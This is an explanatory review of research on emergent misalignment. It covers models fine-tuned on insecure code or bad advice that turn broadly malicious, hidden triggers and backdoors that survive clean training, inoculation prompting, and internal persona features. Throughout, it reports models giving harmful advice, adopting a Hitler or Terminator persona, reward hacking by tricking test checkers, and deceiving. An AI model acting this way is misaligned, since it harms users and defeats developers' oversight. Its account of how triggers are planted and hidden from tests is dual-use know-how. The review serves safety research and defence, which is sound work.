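Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation Truthful AI were studying how well models can describe their own behaviour. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tried questions unrelated to code. When a user said they had had enough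 of their husband, the model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The 20% figure probably overstates the rate, because the researchers picked those questions afterwards for their interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

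Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison. They trained one set on the same requests, but with secure code in the answers. They trained another on the same insecure answers, but with requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only when the answers imply bad intentions.

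In a third comparison, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code models did. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of refusals. The insecure-code model, for example, still refused to give a recipe for napalm.

Early results suggested that context mattered. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers only when asked for code. In GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding examples. But GPT-4o's misalignment also appeared without such prompts, so it was not latent.

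### Harmful data mixed with harmless data

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove this misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They first diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. They trained at least three copies of each model on each mixture and asked each of the eight original questions 100 times, with and without the instruction to answer as a Python string.

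| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-format prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary test barely detected the problem even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code. A small share of harmless conversation was apparently enough to hide an effect that had been obvious in the original experiment. This is probably because the test questions are also conversational, so the harmless examples taught the model how to answer them, while the insecure examples still determined how it answered anything that looked like a request for code.

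Someone building a backdoor deliberately trains the model to behave badly in one context and well elsewhere. Here the same contrast came from combining two datasets, which companies do routinely because different teams and suppliers contribute post-training data in different formats.

The trigger was also fairly broad. Misalignment rose when the researchers put a question inside a template for a web application or a blank Python variable, and rose less when they only mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, they replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad advice about computer security, and the trigger was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

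Averages across questions hide some odd patterns. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, its rate of misaligned answers under the code-format prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and then fell as the share increased. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because they did six training runs at each of three shares. Developers therefore cannot assume that reducing the bad data will reduce hidden misalignment on every question.

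In the code experiment, the harmful and harmless examples differed in both subject and format. To test whether a difference in subject alone was enough, Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset in which every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves with baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the eight questions in their usual form and in a version about fish or the sea.

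With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when choosing guests for a seafood dinner. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched the original model's.

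The paper's summary gives a misalignment rate of zero for ordinary questions, but its detailed graphs show GPT-4.1 giving some misaligned answers to them even with 10% poisonous recipes. The same mixture can therefore hide the problem almost completely in one model but only partly in another.

### Harmless training afterwards

The second remedy was to train the model on harmless conversation after the insecure code. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the code-format prompt fell to 0.41%.

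Dubiński and colleagues describe this 0.41% rate as ten times the rate without the code-format prompt. However, one of the paper's figure captions gives the rate without the prompt as 0.1%, which would make the difference about fourfold, and the discussion gives it as 0%. The counts are so small that one or two answers could account for these discrepancies. Eight questions with 100 answers each, over three training runs, make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers. Without the prompt, one misaligned answer would be 0.04%, about a tenth of 0.41%, while two or three would round to 0.1%.

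If the true counts were ten and three, chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.09, treating the answers as independent). The replications are more convincing, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 with a different set of harmless examples and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 harmless examples. Some misalignment probably survives, but there is very little in GPT-4o.

The remaining misalignment looks even smaller when compared with the mixing result. The sequential model was trained on 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 harmless ones, so 37.5% of its examples were insecure code. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code produced more than 50 times as many misaligned answers under the same prompt. If only the proportion of insecure code mattered, the sequential model should have produced more misaligned answers than the mixed one.

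In the original experiment, the harmful data came last, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be harmless before Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. Including that experiment allows a rough comparison of three training orders.

| Position of the insecure code | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Last | About 20% | 65% |
| Mixed in (20% of the data) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
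| First, then 10,000 harmless examples | 0–0.1% | 0.41% |

Harmful data had more effect the later it came in training, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected a model only when it came last. When insecure examples are mixed with harmless ones, they reinforce the behaviour in code-like contexts until training ends, but when they all come first, nothing reinforces it once the harmless training begins.

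The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different amounts of harmful and harmless data, the sequential model had a separate second round of training, and the code-like prompts were not all the same. A fair test would train three copies of a model on the same 16,000 examples, with the insecure code first for one copy, last for another and mixed in for the third.

The order of training also affects how easily a developer could find the problem. Mixing harmful and harmless data produces a hidden vulnerability strong enough to matter whenever the trigger appears. Training on harmless data afterwards leaves a much weaker one, but testers may need thousands of answers to detect it, even when they know the trigger.

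### Giving the model an excuse

Another approach is to keep the bad answers in the training data but change the requests. The original experiment did this with its teaching examples, and models trained on them seemed safe. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a request about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%, so the hidden effect does not appear in every model.

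Inoculation prompting uses the same idea deliberately. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model goes into use. Anthropic describes a version in which every training prompt encourages the model to cheat on coding tests, to make it less likely to cheat later without the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

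The researchers' explanation is that a model's weights change more when the correct next token was improbable. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words probable, so training on the examples does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Two further results support this explanation. A similar instruction that did not mention the code's flaws failed to prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers also taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, and instructions that relied on such an association worked as inoculations after this training but not before it.

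The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and, more surprisingly, unpopular tastes in art and music. In the last dataset, the model said it liked things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. None of these examples were harmful, so a developer who removed only harmful examples would have kept them all.

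### Triggers left by inoculation

Tan and colleagues already knew that some prompts bring the misalignment back, including one telling the model that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even prompts encouraging honesty can bring it back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then told it to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers at a substantial rate, while the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

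The researchers also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting trigger was present. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. The same instruction reduced the rate to zero in uninoculated models, so inoculation had turned the instruction into a trigger.

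Some inoculated models also returned to the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which is the opposite of the training instruction. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had the same effect in some runs, with rates from 0% to 90%. This is weaker evidence against inoculation, because the joke instruction also raised the rate to 69% in models that had not been inoculated.

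The wording of the inoculation matters too. A second version was a request for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only close paraphrases brought the persona back. Testers could not have predicted from one case how wide the trigger would be in the other. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly were those that produced internal activity similar to that in training. Similarity in wording predicted this less well.

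Part of inoculation's apparent success could come from the change of prompt between training and testing. If a model learns to behave badly only when a particular instruction is present, removing that instruction would seem to cure it, whatever the instruction said. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports evidence that the change of prompt does not explain the whole effect. Instructions that described the bad behaviour protected models better than placebo instructions did, and some of the protection remained even when the training instruction was present.

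However, inoculation can make models more willing to misbehave when a user explicitly asks them to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this happened with two of six models in an earlier study of other behaviours.

### On-policy data and reasoning

In most of these experiments, the model learned from answers that another model had written. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. This difference could affect whether the triggers would appear in a commercial model.

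Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They kept 6,000 questions that both models had answered confidently and wrongly, then fine-tuned each model on either its own answers or the other's, with the same instruction included. When tested with that instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when tested with similar or opposite instructions.

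On-policy training therefore helped GPT-4.1 considerably but did not remove the trigger. In a second comparison with a longer instruction, it substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Training on written reasoning may also help. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason before giving each false answer, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the reasoning and answers. When given the training instruction, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% after training on answers produced without reasoning.

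Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives the falsehoods an innocent explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer. But when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the rate still fell to 6.3%, which was most of the improvement. The answers may have been different after reasoning, or the empty reasoning markers left in the text may have mattered. The results therefore directly support the researchers' suggestion for only the last 3.2 points of the 15.3-point drop.

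### Misalignment after reward hacking

The nearest evidence from a commercial training process comes from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied reward hacking in Anthropic's reinforcement learning in 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by tricking the program that checks the code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to do this became misaligned in other ways too.

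The researchers then gave the models safety training on conversations. Misalignment disappeared in conversation-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This is more worrying than the 0.41% left in GPT-4o, because models are commonly used as agents, while the GPT-4o result involved an odd formatting request. It also fits the pretraining experiments, where later training changed behaviour most in the situations it covered.

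Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in this setting, and Anthropic has begun using it in training its Claude models. The tests behind those figures did not include the training instruction, so they don't show how much misalignment the instruction would have brought back. An offline version of the method, which added the instruction to completed episodes before fine-tuning on them, worked less well and left misalignment mainly in agent tasks.

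Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why the main version worked better than their own experiments might suggest. Its training was on-policy and included reasoning, and cheating on a test may be less closely associated with evil than a Nazi persona. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in full reinforcement learning.

### Triggers absent from the fine-tuning data

The Hitler dataset came from a 2025 paper by Betley and a different group of colleagues on "weird generalization", in which a model trained on narrow data draws a much broader conclusion than the examples state. The formatting trigger was visible in that dataset, but the same paper also introduced inductive backdoors, where the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour.

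In the main example, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the character in the second Terminator film. When they told it the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. Searching the fine-tuning data for bad behaviour would have found none.

The model must have learned the first film's story in its earlier training. Pretraining therefore plays a larger role in inductive backdoors than in the insecure-code experiments, because it supplies the harmful content that fine-tuning then connects to the model's own behaviour. But the film's plot is not a harmful early exposure, since almost any model trained on a wide range of text would have learned it, and there is no reason to think it matters whether this happened near the start or the end of pretraining.

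### How long the effect takes to appear

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed them, and another model scored the results.

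Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code in both training runs. Three other models did so in one of the two runs. Larger models were more susceptible on average (correlation 0.67), but the two or three largest effects could account for this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility.

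Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training, which lasted about 40 steps. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before the difference from the secure-code copies became significant. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference became significant after step 8. The researchers conclude that the effect comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually avoids it.

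Misalignment depends on the size of the weight changes as well as the number of training steps. OpenAI does not let customers inspect GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The results for bad medical advice were less reassuring. All 12 models became misaligned, typically before they had made half of their eventual progress in training. In every case, preventing this by stopping early would have meant giving up more than a tenth of that progress. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm, so some of the misalignment may be what the models were trained to do rather than a side effect.

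Even for insecure code, "safe" meant that the difference from the secure-code copy was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two behaved alike. The researchers therefore tried to provoke the early-stopped models with hostile or code-related instructions. The table gives the share of misaligned completions under some of these instructions.

| Model and instructions | Trained on secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained on insecure code |
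|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to be evil | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, three instructions | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

Stopping Qwen3-235B's training early mostly hid the problem. The early-stopped model passed the ordinary comparison but behaved almost as badly under pressure as the fully trained one. This comes close to the formal test for a latent vulnerability, because the copy trained on secure code shows how much harm the instructions do on their own.

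DeepSeek-V3.1 shows why a comparison copy trained on secure code is necessary. Under two code-related instructions, the early-stopped model gave misaligned completions 36% to 45% of the time, while the secure-code copy did so 60% to 64% of the time. The instructions, or fine-tuning of any kind, were enough to cause the failures, which could be mistaken for a revived vulnerability without the comparison.

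### Fragile results and misleading averages

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's training history changes its response to later harmful data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples corrected it, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as though the earlier training had made it resistant.

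However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had depended on the difference in length. Superficial differences in data could also distort the results of any other experiment that compares models with different training histories. The researchers conclude that both emergent misalignment and its correction are fragile. They tested only one model, and mainly one subject, so the study is stronger evidence that such experiments need careful controls than that the effect isn't real.

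*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the training data and may not occur in every setting. A correction based on one dataset's internal signature can increase misalignment in a model trained on a different dataset.

A low average rate of misalignment can also hide a real change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in particular behaviours, and that fine-tuning increased deception especially consistently. A developer might therefore miss a problem that needs no trigger, because the test averages deception with many behaviours that did not change.

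Developers who know which data might be harmful could get a warning by testing the model on the same subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe behaviour on the training subject predicted the rate on other subjects fairly well, even for models left out of the analysis. Mixed data could weaken this link, since the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on such data behaved badly near the harmful subject and well elsewhere. Bad results on the training subject would still be informative in that case, but good results on other subjects would not show that the model was safe.

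### Fine-tuning is a late exposure

All these experiments introduced the harmful examples after pretraining, and usually after safety training, so their results cannot show whether training data has an unusually strong influence on a model at the start of pretraining.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code. These models may simply have more alignment to lose from any fine-tuning, rather than a predisposition that fine-tuning exposes, because initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (p = 0.50).

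*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared models with different early histories more directly. It used three models with 6.9 billion weights, two of them pretrained on data selected to encourage good behaviour. Without inoculation, harmful fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment in 6.6% to 7.3% of answers across the three models. Strong inoculation cut this to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three. Like Tice and colleagues' results, the similar rates without inoculation suggest that better pretraining data does little to protect a model from later narrow fine-tuning on bad examples.

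Intervening during midtraining has worked better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on risky advice, models inoculated during midtraining gave misaligned answers outside the training subject at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 without inoculation. Some of the midtraining data helped even though it concerned other kinds of unsafe behaviour. Ordinary inoculation, done during fine-tuning, worked about as well outside the training subject and better within it. Still, the result shows that what a model learns before harmful fine-tuning can change how much damage that fine-tuning does.

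## Why later training can hide a behaviour without removing it

When developers train a model on new examples, its weights change to suit those examples. Its behaviour on other inputs changes only if that behaviour depends on the weights that changed. A harmful behaviour can therefore disappear on every input that resembles the later training data but remain on inputs that don't.

### A model with two parameters

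Suppose the chance of bad behaviour is the logistic function of a + bt:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The number a sets the general tendency to behave badly, and b sets how much the trigger adds to it. With a = 0 and b = 2, the model behaves badly 50% of the time without the trigger and 88% of the time with it.

Developers then train the model to behave well, using only inputs without the trigger. Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss:

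slope for a = p, and slope for b = p × t

Because t is 0 in all the training data, b never changes. By the time a has fallen to −7, the model behaves badly 0.09% of the time without the trigger and 0.67% of the time with it. The triggered rate has fallen a long way without any triggered examples, because both cases share a. But the trigger still multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about 7.4 (e²), as it did before.

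Real triggered inputs may share fewer weights with ordinary ones. Let s be the fraction of each change in a that carries over to triggered inputs, so their score is 2 + sa.

| Fraction shared (s) | Bad behaviour without trigger | Bad behaviour with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 0.09% | 56% |
| 0 | 0.09% | 88% |

An ordinary test would give the same result for all four models. When s is 0, the triggered case has its own parameters, so the later training does not change it.

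More of the same training also brings diminishing gains. The slope for a equals p, so each update shrinks as the visible behaviour becomes rarer. At a constant learning rate, cutting the untriggered rate from 50% to 1% takes about 100 units of training, and cutting it from 50% to 0.1% takes about 1,000.

Dubiński and colleagues similarly describe emergent misalignment as having an unconditional part that standard tests detect and a conditional part that appears only when triggered.

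We can extend the score to cover the pirate experiment by subtracting c, the strength of a competing habit such as talking like a pirate, which gives a + bt − c. With a = −7, b = 14 and c = 0, a backdoored model produces the planted phrase 99.9% of the time when the trigger is present. Raising c to 14 cuts this to 0.09%, and returning c to zero restores the 99.9% rate because a and b never changed. This formula does not account for backdoors that returned while the same training continued, because its rates only fall during that training.

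### Which later data reaches a dormant behaviour

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data will remove a backdoor if the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. Larger learning rates remove the backdoor faster. The two-parameter model doesn't meet this condition because its loss on untriggered inputs is completely flat along b. A large network probably has many directions that are nearly flat.

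Experiments on real networks look more like the flat case. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on clean and triggered inputs while networks with four types of backdoor went through ordinary fine-tuning. The networks tended to stay in a region where the backdoor still worked. The researchers suggest pushing the weights further from their starting point. Forceful pirate training may have worked better than gentle training because it moved the weights further.

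The same problem occurs in models that handle both images and text. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data left five of six backdoors in the LLaVA model with success rates above 83% on a set of captioned photographs. In another model, fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.20%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The paper's own method, which removes only the internal directions that the backdoor has taken over, worked in every setting tested, usually with no loss of ordinary performance.

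Clean data is better at removing a planted behaviour when it contradicts that behaviour. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports that clean training erased backdoors in speech models for transcription, gender and age, but only muted one that made the model label emotions wrongly. According to the researchers, a recording could plausibly sound either fearful or angry, so learning the correct label does not rule out the planted one. The same pattern appeared with Kleinman and colleagues' number tables.

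How far training spreads to new inputs can also depend on details that seem unimportant. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When a sentence stating the rule came before each training answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. An unrelated sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. Their experiment taught a behaviour rather than removing one, but it suggests that corrective examples might affect the model's behaviour on more kinds of input if they include a general reason.

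Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured something close to s. They compared the changes that harmful fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity on the training prompts with the changes it made on test prompts. The more the model's activity on the two sets of prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similar the changes were. This supports the coverage argument, although the result is a correlation and the researchers examined one layer at a time.

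Corrective training in GPT-4o had the same limit. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers started with a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it for 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But after longer training, the health-advice version was still more likely to write insecure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects, but had done less to reduce the habit of writing insecure code that caused it.

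Training a model to ignore a known trigger may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other small changes to an image could still activate an image network's backdoor after researchers had reduced the network's response to the original trigger to chance level. The researchers had to design these changes separately for each image and each network. Networks without backdoors also make mistakes on specially designed images, so such tests need a clean network for comparison.

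Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied fine-tuning on small artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" that altered how the model used them. Further fine-tuning on a related task revived a hidden ability within a few steps. Safety training could hide a harmful behaviour in the same way, leaving it easy to revive, though the experiments only concerned abilities.

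### Characters learned in pretraining

None of this explains why training on bad code should affect a model's answers about marriage or world government. According to the persona account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so a model can easily fit a dataset of bad advice by acting more like a villain, which also brings out the villain's other habits.

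The main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity as it processed pretraining text. They compared the original GPT-4o with misaligned versions and selected the 1,000 features whose activity on test prompts rose most in the misaligned versions. They then tested each feature by steering.

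The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comic villain, and steering the misaligned versions away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strongest features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

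The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers or insecure code, and these models became misaligned too. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. The reward was just a number and didn't describe a persona, so the models had probably learned it before this training.

These features came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned, so they could be signs of misalignment rather than something that made it possible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

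Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. To trace the features back to pretraining text, they searched a million web documents for text linked to them and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

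This is the closest that research on emergent misalignment has come to identifying a source in early data. But finding text linked to a feature does not show that the text created the feature, or that a model trained without that text would resist harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues' filtered model became misaligned like the others, but their filter targeted text about AI and would have left in most text about human villains. Removing text about villains in general would be a stronger test. It might also make the model harder to correct, if Li and colleagues' results with 4chan text also apply to text about villains.

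If the persona account is right, almost any model trained on ordinary web text would learn a villain character, not just a few badly trained ones. Models would differ mainly in how easily a later prompt or further training brings that character out.

Protective features may account for some of that difference. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features, related to answering questions and giving advice, that can restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. Most of them can do little to cause misalignment in a healthy one. A model could therefore become vulnerable because its protective features are weak, even if its villain features show no unusual activity.

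The OpenAI researchers also compared models with and without safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made both versions of GPT-4o about equally misaligned. Reinforcement learning made the version of o3-mini without safety training substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. This is similar to a diathesis-stress interaction, but safety training is a late stage of training, and models without it are usually less safe from the start.

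### Explanations from geometry

Other explanations don't involve characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to the same training task. If so, training would tend to find "be harmful" before "be harmful about medicine", whether or not the general solution resembles a character.

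Different harmful datasets also seem to change models in similar ways. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction in one misaligned model's activations that researchers could use to remove misalignment from models trained on other datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* finds a similar convergence in the changes to models' weights.

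The overlap between features that Li and colleagues described could also cause training on one behaviour to strengthen a harmful one. With an overlap of 0.3, strengthening one feature by 10 units strengthens the other by 3. Fine-tuning on insecure code could strengthen harmful features just because their directions are close to those of the features the model uses for the code. A 2026 paper by Minegishi and colleagues explains emergent misalignment through this kind of overlap.

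These explanations differ on where hidden misalignment should reappear, although the research behind them was mostly not about latency. On the persona account, it should return in any context that suits the character, even one unlike the harmful training data. Harmless training would make the character less likely to appear without erasing it, because knowing about villains still helps the model predict fiction. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit this account well, since their triggers brought back broad misalignment and not just bad code.

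If overlap is the cause, misalignment should return when a prompt produces internal activity similar to the activity during the harmful training, whatever the prompt means. The study of inoculated Qwen2.5 models found roughly this. Similarity in internal activity predicted the return of a behaviour better than similarity in wording did.

The efficiency explanation suggests that hidden misalignment might be fragile, because harmless examples in the training mixture rule out general misalignment and leave the model with a narrower, less stable solution. Researchers could test this by training a conditionally misaligned model on unrelated data and checking whether the trigger still works.

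The accounts may also be compatible. A villain character could be the shared direction that different datasets strengthen, and it could be an efficient solution because it was broadly useful in pretraining. That different datasets converge is therefore poor evidence for choosing one account over the other.

### Reversing fine-tuning from inside

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested whether a fine-tuned model can still work with the internal activity of its earlier version. They ran the same prompt through both versions, replaced the fine-tuned version's activity at one layer with the earlier version's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the answer.

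The fine-tuned models often went back to their earlier behaviour while still writing fluently. In six comparisons between a base model and its aligned version, refusals of harmful requests fell to almost zero in two models and by roughly half in three others. Random noise of the same size left refusals intact, so disruption alone did not cause the drop.

The method also reversed harmful fine-tuning. In two Qwen2.5 models trained on bad medical advice, replacing the activity about 40% of the way through the layers removed almost all of the broad misalignment. Two backdoors persisted until the replacement was made about 70% of the way through. This may mean that trigger-dependent behaviour involves more of the network, but the backdoored models belonged to different families, and one of the two backdoor results is based on only 30 prompts.

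Restoring a behaviour with the earlier model's activity does not prove that the fine-tuned model had kept it, because the earlier model supplies part of the computation. In Sharma and Trivedi's tests on models trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge, restoring the original activity brought the knowledge back, but they acknowledge that the original model could have provided it. A separate check recovered part of the lost accuracy using only a model trained to forget, so some of the knowledge had probably survived.

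They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse even when the earlier activity was present. Its refusal rate under this intervention rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary refusal training. These figures come from the activity-replacement test, although the paper's introduction describes them as a gain against unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Against 26 jailbreak techniques, the refusal rate rose from 51.0% to 74.6%, compared with 68.5% after ordinary refusal training, which varied widely between runs. The training helped most in the situation it covered, as the two-parameter model would predict.

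### Reading the traces of training

A behaviour that doesn't show in a model's answers may still leave a trace in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to look for one. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activity on the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it answered unrelated questions, the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

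They tested the method on 33 models with four kinds of unusual training, including false facts and harmful advice. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded its answers.

| What the agent could use | Found the general subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activity differences only | 82% | 24% |
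| Up to 50 test prompts, no activity differences | 39% | 1% |

The success rates are impressive, but these models were unusually easy to interpret. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by keeping its representation of that subject active all the time. The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. When they added as much web text as there was original data, no agent reliably identified even the general subject. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

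This is a serious problem for detecting conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also trained many of their models on mixed data, which might hide the trace in a model's activity as well as the behaviour in its answers. The two studies used different data, so someone would need to test this by applying the trace method to conditionally misaligned models.

Some internal signs appear before ordinary tests detect a problem. When the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, activity in the toxic-persona feature rose noticeably with only 5% bad examples. Misalignment scores stayed at 0% until at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

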